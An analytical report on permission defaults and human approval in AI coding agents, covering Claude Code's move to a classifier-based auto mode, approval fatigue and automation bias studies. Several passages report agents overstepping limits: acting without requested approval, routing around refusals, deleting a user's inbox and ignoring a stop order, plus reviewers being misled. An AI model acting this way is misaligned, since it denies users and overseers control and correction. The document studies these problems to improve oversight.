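Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the best-documented case of a safe default in an AI product. New users started on manual approval until August 2026, and Anthropic has published several measures of how many people moved away from that setting. By summer 2026, a quarter of sessions began with no approval step, and about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules exempting some actions from approval. Anthropic then replaced the default, and a classifier now makes most of the approval decisions that users used to make.

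### What the settings do

Users of coding agents can choose manual approval, auto mode or bypass mode, and can also write rules that approve some actions in advance. The actions that matter most are file edits, internet connections and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

| Setting | Who decides whether a command runs | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action (manual mode) | The user, every time | Read each request and answer it |
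| Standing allow rule | The user, once, for a whole class of commands | Write a rule, or click "don't ask again" |
| Automated review (auto mode) | A classifier | Nothing, unless the classifier keeps blocking the agent |
| No approval (bypass mode) | Nobody | Nothing |

Standing rules can be much broader than they look. A user who is tired of approving small scripts might allow every command that begins with "python". But a program written in Python can delete a folder or upload a password file, so the rule permits nearly anything.

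A sandbox is a separate control that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, no matter who approved the command. An agent in a sandbox with no internet access can't upload a file to a stranger's server unless someone lets it run outside the sandbox.

Claude Code also has two modes in which the agent works differently. In one, it edits files in the project folder without asking but still asks before running most commands. In the other, it researches and writes a plan, and changes no code until the user approves it. Users and employers can write deny rules, which according to Anthropic's documentation block an action in every mode, including bypass.

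### Where each product starts

| Product | Starting setting | Automated review | No approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, since autumn 2026 | Automated review | On | Available through a setting or a start-up flag |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Free to work inside a sandbox, asks before leaving it | Off | Off |
| CoCo (Snowflake) | "Default Approvals" | Available as a preview | Available in the same menu |

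Codex's default setting is looser than manual mode in Claude Code. The agent can read and edit files in the project folder and run routine commands there, and it asks for permission only before using the internet or accessing something outside the folder. OpenAI's guide to permissions recommends this mode for most tasks. To switch to automated review or full access, desktop app users must first enable that mode in the app's settings, which adds it to the permissions menu, and then select it there.

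Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes a picker at the bottom of the chat box, with an option that turns off approval for every action, including commands that change a company's database. The page warns users to do this only for projects they trust.

### Did the cautious default hold?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approve, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. Anthropic describes the rise as gradual and thinks it reflects growing trust and users adjusting the product to suit themselves.

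Selection probably explains part of the rise. The study came out in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day since September. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new users turn approval off on their first day and nobody changes the setting after that. If half of those 200 and a sixth of the other 800 become heavy users, 100 of the 233 heavy users run without approval. That is 43%, up from 20% of all new users. Comparing the same people's first and seven-hundredth sessions would show how much of the rise comes from individuals changing their behavior.

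Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) contains three more figures from around June, which measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| 49.5% | Active command-line users who had written at least one rule allowing shell commands | How often the rule spared them a prompt |
| 62% | Users who had ever used bypass mode, or had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | Whether they did so once or every day |
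| 25% | Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | How many people those sessions belong to |

The 62% figure is the weakest evidence that the default failed, because someone who once clicked "don't ask again" for the command that runs their tests counts the same as someone who never sees a prompt. The first two figures also tend to rise over time whatever people prefer, because anyone who has ever written a rule stays in the count. Anthropic reports that the share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

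The breadth of the rules matters more. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% allow a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear from the announcement whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. In the second, about half did, or 24% of all users.

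About 25% of sessions started in bypass mode, which is the most direct measure of how many sessions had no protection. But heavy users count many times in this figure. For example, 100 of 1,000 users might run ten sessions a week while the other 900 run one. If half of the heavy users always chose bypass mode, they would account for 500 of 1,900 sessions, or 26%, although they are only 5% of users.

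Some of the remaining 75% of sessions also lacked full manual approval. If broad rules were as common in those sessions as among users generally, between 39% and 57% of all sessions started with neither bypass mode nor a broad rule, depending on which of the two readings of Anthropic's percentages is right. The share with full manual approval could be lower, because some users had already chosen auto mode when it was optional, and people with broad rules probably run more sessions. So the default as Anthropic designed it probably applied to about half of sessions or fewer.

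The manual approval default persisted poorly compared with Microsoft's security defaults, which more than 80% of new customer organisations left on. Low persistence doesn't show how large the default's effect was, though. If users had started in bypass mode, very few might have switched approval on, in which case the manual default was still protecting many sessions that would otherwise have had no check.

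Anthropic argues that users who stop approving each action may still be supervising the agent. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), and experienced users in about 9%. The higher rate is some evidence that experienced users actively monitor the agent. But new users see a prompt before each action and can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt.

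People also interrupt agents mainly for reasons other than safety. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons they gave for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or picked a bad approach (54%). Only 34% said they had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Even a user who is watching may interrupt too late to stop a deletion.

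People outside Anthropic's user base behave similarly. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frustrated Codex users inside the company switched to full access or wrote rules that were too permissive. A "sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with all approvals off. These users work at a company that builds agents, so ignorance of the risks is unlikely to be the main explanation.

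### Why prompts wear a default down

A small model shows how the effort of answering prompts adds up. Let n be the number of prompts a day, t the seconds that each one costs, and b the number of seconds a day that the user thinks the protection is worth. Let c be the one-off cost of changing the setting and D the number of days the user expects to keep using the product. The user gains by switching approval off if

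D × (n × t − b) > c

For a data setting, n is zero, so the left side is never positive and users who value the protection at all will keep the default. Suppose an agent's user thinks approval is worth five minutes a day (b = 300), each prompt takes ten seconds, and changing the setting takes one minute. With 20 prompts a day, the user keeps the default, however easy it is to change. With 60 prompts, approval takes ten minutes a day, five more than the user thinks it is worth, so switching is worthwhile within the first day.

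Making the setting harder to change barely helps keep prompts on. If switching took ten minutes instead of one, it would still save time overall for anyone who expected to use the agent for more than two days. An extra page kept many people from refusing cookies, but visitors gain very little by refusing them, while users who switch off prompts benefit every day.

Users can also save time by approving requests without reading them, which reduces t to about a second. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that approving everything by hand defeats the point of working faster, "because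 every 10 seconds I have to click something".

These are self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues think they probably understate the share who have become less careful. Still, 77% of the same respondents said they more carefully check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56% said they would never let an agent act as the system's administrator. Another 22% refused any blanket permission and preferred to answer each time. For that group b is high, and a default that asks less often leaves them worse off.

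In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also approved actions without close review more often than others for six of the seven types.

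Wu and colleagues recruited through social media and a paid panel and discarded about two-thirds of the submissions as unreliable, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. But the pattern fits the model. Developers who use agents for important work may well value protection more, but they probably also face more prompts.

Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who gave their agents more freedom made up for it with other precautions. More freedom went with less scrutiny in 48 of 77 comparisons, and with greater use of safeguards in none of 110. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much freedom people gave their agents, compared with only 2% for differences between kinds of work. A default that suits the average developer will therefore be wrong for many developers, whatever task they are doing.

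Companies can also reduce how often agents ask people for approval. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval from a person or an AI reviewer. Under Codex's default, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. With automated review, an AI reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so only three actions reached a human.

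Users may also review requests more carefully when they see fewer of them. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, according to Anthropic's August announcement. Users might see dozens of permission requests for each plan, so they may pay more attention to plans. But a plan is also easier to disagree with than a command, and rejecting one improves the result, which could also explain the gap.

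Anthropic has also made it easier to switch permission settings. Since a mid-2026 version of Claude Code, many prompts for shell commands have included the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which takes no more effort to choose than approving the command. The option appears when the user is likely to be most annoyed, so choosing it is poor evidence of what people prefer. It does, however, steer them towards automated review rather than no check at all.

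### The switch to auto mode

Auto mode began as an optional preview for people on the Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced it, described the existing default, which asked for approval before every file write and shell command, as "purposefully conservative". Auto mode was meant to give people who were skipping permissions altogether a safer alternative.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode immediately runs tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can undo them with version control. A classifier checks all other actions. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking. If that judgement is to block, the classifier reasons at greater length before deciding.

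The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to allow a command. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files that the agent has read, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. When the classifier blocks something, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user gets ordinary permission prompts again.

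In Anthropic's early tests, the full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully checks every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression". It has since strengthened the classifier, and in tests by the safety company Apollo Research, the share of simulated attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%.

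On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans from 14 August. It remained optional for Enterprise customers and for people using Claude through cloud providers. On 22 October Anthropic said the default would extend the following week to most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and that it would email Enterprise administrators before changing their default. By late November, according to its documentation, the newest versions of Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law still start in manual mode, as do scripted runs with nobody present to answer.

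People who had chosen a different mode kept it after the change. Individual and Team users of Claude Code see a single question about switching, and their setting stays the same if they decline.

| User before the change | Mode afterwards | Likely effect on protection |
|---|---|---|
| Never set a mode, and read prompts carefully | Auto mode, after a notice | Lower, for the actions that the classifier misses |
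| Never set a mode, and approved without reading | Auto mode, after a notice | Higher |
| Never set a mode, but had a broad allow rule | Auto mode, which ignores the broad rule | Higher |
| Set manual mode in the settings file | Manual mode, unless they accept the switch | None |
| Set bypass mode in the settings file | Bypass mode, unless they accept the switch | None, or higher if they accept |
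| Starts in bypass mode with a command-line flag | Bypass mode | None |

The people in the first row have the most reason to complain. They liked manual approval but had never needed to choose it because it was already the default. Their settings were identical to those of people who had never thought about the matter, so Anthropic moved both groups to the new default. Asking users to choose would have separated the two groups, but it would have meant one more interruption. A new default has the least effect on people who always run in bypass mode, who can lose the most from a careless agent.

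Auto mode is a looser default than manual approval, but it could prevent more harm. If the quarter of sessions in bypass mode stay there and all the others run in auto mode, the classifier covers about 75% of sessions. At a miss rate of 17%, it would stop about 62 of every 100 dangerous actions. Manual approval, the old default, fully covered perhaps 39% to 57% of sessions, so it would have stopped 39 to 57 of those actions if users had caught every dangerous request. Paid testers in Anthropic's own experiment caught very few. This rough calculation assumes that dangerous actions are spread evenly over sessions and that the early miss rate is right. At a miss rate of 30%, the classifier would stop about 52, and manual approval could stop more if users caught every dangerous request.

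Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is encouraging, but because these are shares of flagged sessions, it could appear even if both modes were equally dangerous. For example, if ten in every 10,000 sessions did serious harm in both modes, and the system flagged 160 manual sessions and 400 auto mode sessions per 10,000, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.5%. Auto mode was also still optional at the time, so its users had chosen it, and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it says that business customers who adopt auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

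Users should be more likely to keep using auto mode than they were manual approval, because it rarely interrupts them. The payroll company Gusto found that auto mode's classifier had blocked something in about 10% of the company's sessions. But a user could keep auto mode for years without noticing whether the classifier catches anything, so a high retention rate would be weak evidence that the default is safe. It would be much better to compare the rate of serious accidents among users Anthropic moved to auto mode with the rate in a random group left on manual approval for a few more months.

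### The objections from security research

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems for letting users control what agents may do. They also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Their main complaint about the commercial agents is that users must choose between the extremes of answering a stream of prompts and handing the decisions to an AI reviewer they can't inspect and can barely adjust. They give Claude Code's auto mode as an example of AI review and call bypass mode riskier still.

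The starting settings they found varied more than the companies' general descriptions suggest:

| Agent | What Michael and Roesner found |
|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Asked by default, but sometimes approved an action itself under "Needs approval" without telling the user |
| Claude Cowork | Asked by default, with no way in the app to withdraw access to a folder once a session had it |
| ChatGPT, ordinary chat | Asked about every action that had a permission setting, with no way to approve in advance |
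| ChatGPT agent mode | Offered no permission settings for its remote browser, and opened Gmail there without asking |
| Codex | Asked by default, with automated review off until the user enabled it |

The result for the Claude chatbot matters most for defaults. Michael and Roesner left the setting on "Needs approval", but the chatbot created a draft email without asking. When they asked why, it answered that their request had implied permission. That may have been a sensible reading of the request, but a user who kept the setting in order to be asked would not have been asked.

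The academic proposals have three aims, and none of the 21 systems achieves all of them. Twelve reduce the user's effort, eleven define their rules formally, and twelve enforce their rules without relying on an AI model's judgement. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which commercial agents mostly allow. The researchers' criticism is fair, but they don't yet have a finished alternative.

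Defenders of AI reviewers can reply that no simple fixed rule can determine whether a user who wrote "clean up old branches" meant to delete the copies that colleagues share, while a classifier that reads the conversation might. The rules that users write are also often the problem, as the "python" rules show. Trębacz and colleagues make roughly this case for Codex's automated review, but they concede that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that it can't be relied on against a model that deliberately hides what it is doing.

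Sandboxes and AI reviewers can be used together. A sandbox is a fixed limit that takes almost no effort from the user, and it handled most actions in OpenAI's sample. An AI reviewer can then judge the few requests to go beyond it. Anthropic's August announcement also describes a category of actions that the classifier is meant never to approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party. To take these actions, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. An extra prompt is most likely to be worth the interruption for actions like these.

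### Permissions that people grant in advance

Another proposal is for agents to learn each user's preferences so they can stop asking for permission. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with 203 Americans in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and decided whether it could share particular pieces of their data with particular services, such as a travel booking site. For each request, they could choose to share always, share once, refuse once or refuse always.

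On average, participants chose "always share" in 34% of cases and "never share" in 11%, and asked to be consulted next time in the remaining 55%. Salerno and colleagues cite another study with a similar result, in which people who could set rules in advance mostly chose "ask". But nobody in either study had answered prompts for months. Asking to be consulted takes little effort in a questionnaire, and the developers who had to answer prompts at work often stopped reading them.

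People chose "always share" in 56% of entertainment cases but 22% of financial ones. An agent that asked before sharing bank details but not film preferences would match these choices better than an agent with one setting for everything, and it would produce fewer prompts.

Participants were worse at judging what data a task needed. In some questions, the assistant asked for data the task didn't require. Participants shared this data about 78% of the time when they didn't notice it was unnecessary, and about 38% of the time when they did. Only 3% of participants never shared more than necessary.

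Wu and colleagues used these answers to build a model that predicted participants' decisions with 85% accuracy. Accuracy was 67% without any record of a person's earlier choices, and a few past answers raised it by about 11 points. A system like this would reduce the number of prompts, but it would also learn people's mistakes, because it learns to predict what they chose and not what the task needed. The risk is greater if it learns from real approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because a user who has approved the same kind of command fifty times may have wanted it each time or may have stopped reading the prompts.

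## Human review when it is the default

A person stands between an automated system and its effects when a user must approve an AI agent's actions or a clerk must sign off each automated decision. It is easy to check that such a step exists, but finding out whether the person stops anything takes a different measurement. A company can calculate the approval rate, which is the share of prompts a reviewer approves, from its logs. The logs are not enough to calculate the detection rate, which is the share of dangerous actions a reviewer stops, because they don't record which actions were dangerous.

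### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August announcement. An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93%. The company thinks the high rate suggests that many users click through by reflex. That may be true, but the rate alone can't show it, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were safe.

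Let p be the share of requests that are dangerous, d the detection rate, and f the share of safe requests that the reviewer refuses anyway. Then

approval rate = 1 − p × d − (1 − p) × f

Suppose 10 of every 10,000 requests are dangerous.

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused | Safe requests refused | Approval rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Careful but fussy | 10 | 290 | 97% | 100% |
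| Refuses only commands that would waste time | 0 | 300 | 97% | 0% |
| Never reads | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The approval rates of a perfect reviewer and one who never reads differ by a tenth of a percentage point. A reviewer can approve nearly all ordinary actions and still catch most harmful ones. In early tests, Anthropic's own classifier allowed 99.6% of ordinary actions, a higher approval rate than that of human users, and stopped 83% of the 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The rise in users' approval rate from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because users may have grown careless or better models may have proposed fewer bad commands.

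Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they don't approve everything out of habit. But the rejection rate doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans, because Anthropic has not published how many of the rejected plans were dangerous. Measuring that requires knowing in advance which requests are bad, and the simplest way is to insert a bad request deliberately.

### One dangerous command per session

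Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

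The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6% (about 12% to 16% allowing for sampling error). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that testers approved 800 of the commands the classifier blocked and refused six that it allowed. By subtraction, the testers and the classifier both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
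|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers' review to the classifier would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, they should have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that got past it, but they refused six. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so a company can't assume that human reviewers will catch what the classifier misses.

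Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, a decline in attention as prompts pile up, would produce this pattern. It also fits older research on monitoring for rare signals, which *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) sums up as showing that people detect a smaller share of signals as the signals get rarer and the watch gets longer.

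Fatigue may not explain all of the drop. Testers who click fastest reach their fiftieth prompt soonest, so those who saw the dangerous command late may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when the command appeared. Fatigue also can't be the main reason for the poor result, because testers missed 83% of the commands even early on. Cutting the number of prompts might bring a tired reviewer back to catching 17%, which is still very low.

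There are good reasons to doubt that 13.6% applies to working developers. Anthropic sells the classifier, commissioned the study, and published it to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had nothing at stake, and someone who believes the environment is disposable has little reason to refuse anything. Testing with clearly dangerous commands may also have favoured the classifier, because its misses in real sessions came mostly from misjudging what the user had agreed to. The error could also run in the other direction, since real dangers are probably much rarer than one per session and real developers don't know that anyone is watching.

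Willison agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would have got past auto mode. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting attacks.

Even if working developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch 41%, less than half the classifier's rate. When manual approval was the default, it probably covered only 39% to 57% of Claude Code sessions in full. It would have stopped 5 to 8 of every 100 dangerous actions at the testers' detection rate and 16 to 23 at three times that rate. Auto mode would stop about 62 if people in bypass mode stay there.

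### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from May and June 2026, where, unlike in the experiment, real damage was possible. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

An AI model graded the harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live company database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Scores of 7 or more counted as serious harm, but there was a gap at every severity level Anthropic tested.

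This doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. The flagging alone could produce a gap, and users had chosen their own mode, probably to suit their work. Someone with access to a live database may keep manual approval on because a mistake there would be serious, and would be more likely to have a serious accident under any setting. People who choose auto mode may leave the agent running on longer tasks, which would bias the comparison the other way.

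It is also unclear how much human review the manual sessions involved, because Anthropic's figures don't separate commands that users approved at a prompt from commands allowed by a rule they may have written months earlier. If most of the harmful commands had prompts, the 6.3% is evidence that people approve dangerous requests, but if standing rules allowed most of them, it reflects the rules more.

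### People who wrote their own rules

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people who don't work in software. The 113 Americans in the analysis each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of emails, a trip to the airport and tidying up in the evening. The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. Eleven were part of the job, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

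Yan compared three designs. One group approved or denied every action. A second group had automated triage, in which an AI model let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the participant. The third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five routine actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically for this group.

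| | Approved each action | Automated triage | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | About 40% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

All three groups let nearly all requested actions through. After adjustment, the people with rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than those who approved each action (interval 8 to 32 points). Their 14.5-point gap with the triage group was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

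Rules did so badly because participants mostly chose not to decide in advance. Of the 140 rules they wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "do it automatically". The table shows what happened to the 245 unrequested actions that the 35 participants faced in total.

| Rule that applied | Actions | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Do it automatically | 15 | 15 | 0 |
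| Ask me first | 199 | 133, after the participant approved | 66, after the participant refused |

People approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. People with rules approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them as prompts, compared with 40% for people who saw every action and 46% for the triage group.

Part of this difference could come from who saw the prompts. Participants who had written "never" for private information no longer saw those requests, which removed some likely refusers. But that can't be the whole explanation. For spending money, 31 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and 19 of them bought the lounge pass. Even if the other four would all have refused it, 54% of the group would have bought it, compared with 32% of the people asked to approve each action. Writing rules may have made participants feel that they had already dealt with the risk,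 but Yan's experiment can't show whether it did.

The middle setting, "ask", protects people only if they refuse when prompted. None of the eleven required actions involved private information, so participants could have set a "never" rule for it without hindering the task. Only ten did. Another 23 chose "ask", and 17 of those let the assistant read their private messages. Before the task, participants had also said what they would want in example situations. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" to a matching example later saw a prompt for that action, and in 24 of those cases the person approved it. People in all three groups said they felt in control, with no reliable difference between the groups.

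The triage group's result matters for products that pass doubtful actions to the user. The model sent participants all seven unrequested actions and only three of the eleven requested ones, so they should have refused most of the prompts they saw. They saw fewer prompts than people who had to approve every action and spent longer on each, about 12 seconds compared with about 8, but they were no stricter and still let nearly half of the unrequested actions through. A model that blocked what it flagged would have stopped all seven unrequested actions, along with the three requested ones.

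Yan's study is small, and participants had nothing at stake. After the first round of recruitment, Yan added people only to the group with rules. In the original randomised sample, which had 16 people in that group, the gap between the rules group and the per-action approval group was slightly larger, at 25 points.

### Why people caught more in one study than in the other

People who approved each action stopped 60% of the unrequested ones in Yan's study, more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers stopped. The results aren't directly comparable, because an unrequested action isn't necessarily dangerous. Thirty of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm their flight, and many may have been glad of the call. Excluding that call, participants stopped 68% of the unrequested actions. The studies also differ in ways that should affect detection.

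Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved, while Anthropic's testers saw commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect, and a few reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, and even a careful reader learns almost nothing about that from the prompt. The reports cover only cases where damage occurred, so they don't show how often reviewers succeed.

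Bad actions were also far more common in Yan's study, at seven in 18 compared with one per session for the testers. Someone who has just seen a suspicious request has reason to check the next one closely. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people checking an agent's work, gives some evidence that this effect exists but is brief. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after an obvious failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When the agent had done one task correctly in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but a single success seems to have been enough to make people less careful. Participants who missed a defect were often very confident that they had not missed one.

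The number of prompts probably mattered less. Yan's participants answered only 18 at most, but the testers caught only about 17% of the commands that came early in their sessions. Yan's participants had also answered eight questions about similar actions just before the task, so they had such actions in mind.

An approval rate is a poor measure of reviewers' judgement because it also depends on how often actions go beyond the task. The people who saw every action approved about 73% of them. With the same judgement, they would have approved 94% if only one action in 1,000 had gone beyond the task.

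Better displays may not make human review more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people check an agent's work. With an ordinary list of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had a large impact. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

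### What developers say about their own reviewing

People who use agents at work tend to rate their own reviewing more favourably than these experiments suggest. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, though only 48% said they read the requests carefully. Although 73% believed they fully understood how their agent behaves, almost half of the 18 people interviewed described their understanding as partial or absent. The survey respondents were volunteers from professional networks and online forums who reported on their own habits, so the survey can't show how many dangerous requests they would catch.

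How carefully people review an agent's work depends on the situation. About 64% said they look harder at requests they didn't expect, and 31% said they take more care at work than on personal projects. However, 32% said they watch an agent less closely once it has worked reliably several times. That is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it leaves people least attentive when errors are rare. Deadlines can also reduce review. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something said they would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

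Many developers do their main checking outside the prompts. In the survey, 74% review the agent's changes by hand, and 52% check the result once the agent has finished. That works for code, which they can restore to an earlier version, but checking afterward can't recall a file the agent has uploaded or restore a database that had no backup. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, so that busy people can tell which prompts to read carefully.

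Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One interviewee, using Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, refused several requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that approach respected the refusals. An experiment that counts every refusal as a success misses this problem.

Sometimes there is no review step. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. She needed a setting that the software enforces, because a model may fail to follow an instruction.

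### Doctors and recruiters

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). The EU's data protection supervisor, in its briefing series TechDispatch (2025), warns against assuming that reviewers have the authority and means to overrule the system.

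Even doctors trained to use AI can be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, accuracy on those was about 28 points lower.

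According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Consulting it was optional, the doctors had training, and they made the final decision, but the errors still got through. However, the trial was small and the cases were fictional.

Experience helps to some extent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

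| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of the most experienced readers by 37 points and that of the least experienced by 60. Reviewers who know the work well enough to do it alone are evidently better at disagreeing with a machine. The researchers began with ten correct ratings to build trust, which probably exaggerated the effect.

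Results on hiring are mixed. In an experiment by EU Policy Lab (2025), HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice, and were just as likely to follow a system that ignored fairness as one designed to be fair. *BiasLab* (2026) cites another experiment in which people chose the candidates that a race-biased AI favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without the AI chose candidates from each group at equal rates. That account is second-hand and gives the highest rate, so the typical effect may have been smaller.

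*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that human review made AI-recommended shortlists fairer by gender. On a scale where higher is fairer, the AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, and the shortlists that recruiters made from them scored 0.791. Recruiters who searched without the AI scored 0.813, so review closed about four-fifths of the gap between the AI and the recruiters' own work. Recruiters can correct an AI's bias only to the extent that their own choices are less biased, as they were here. A mostly male shortlist may also be easier to notice than one wrong diagnosis among six.

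### When people have to ask for a review

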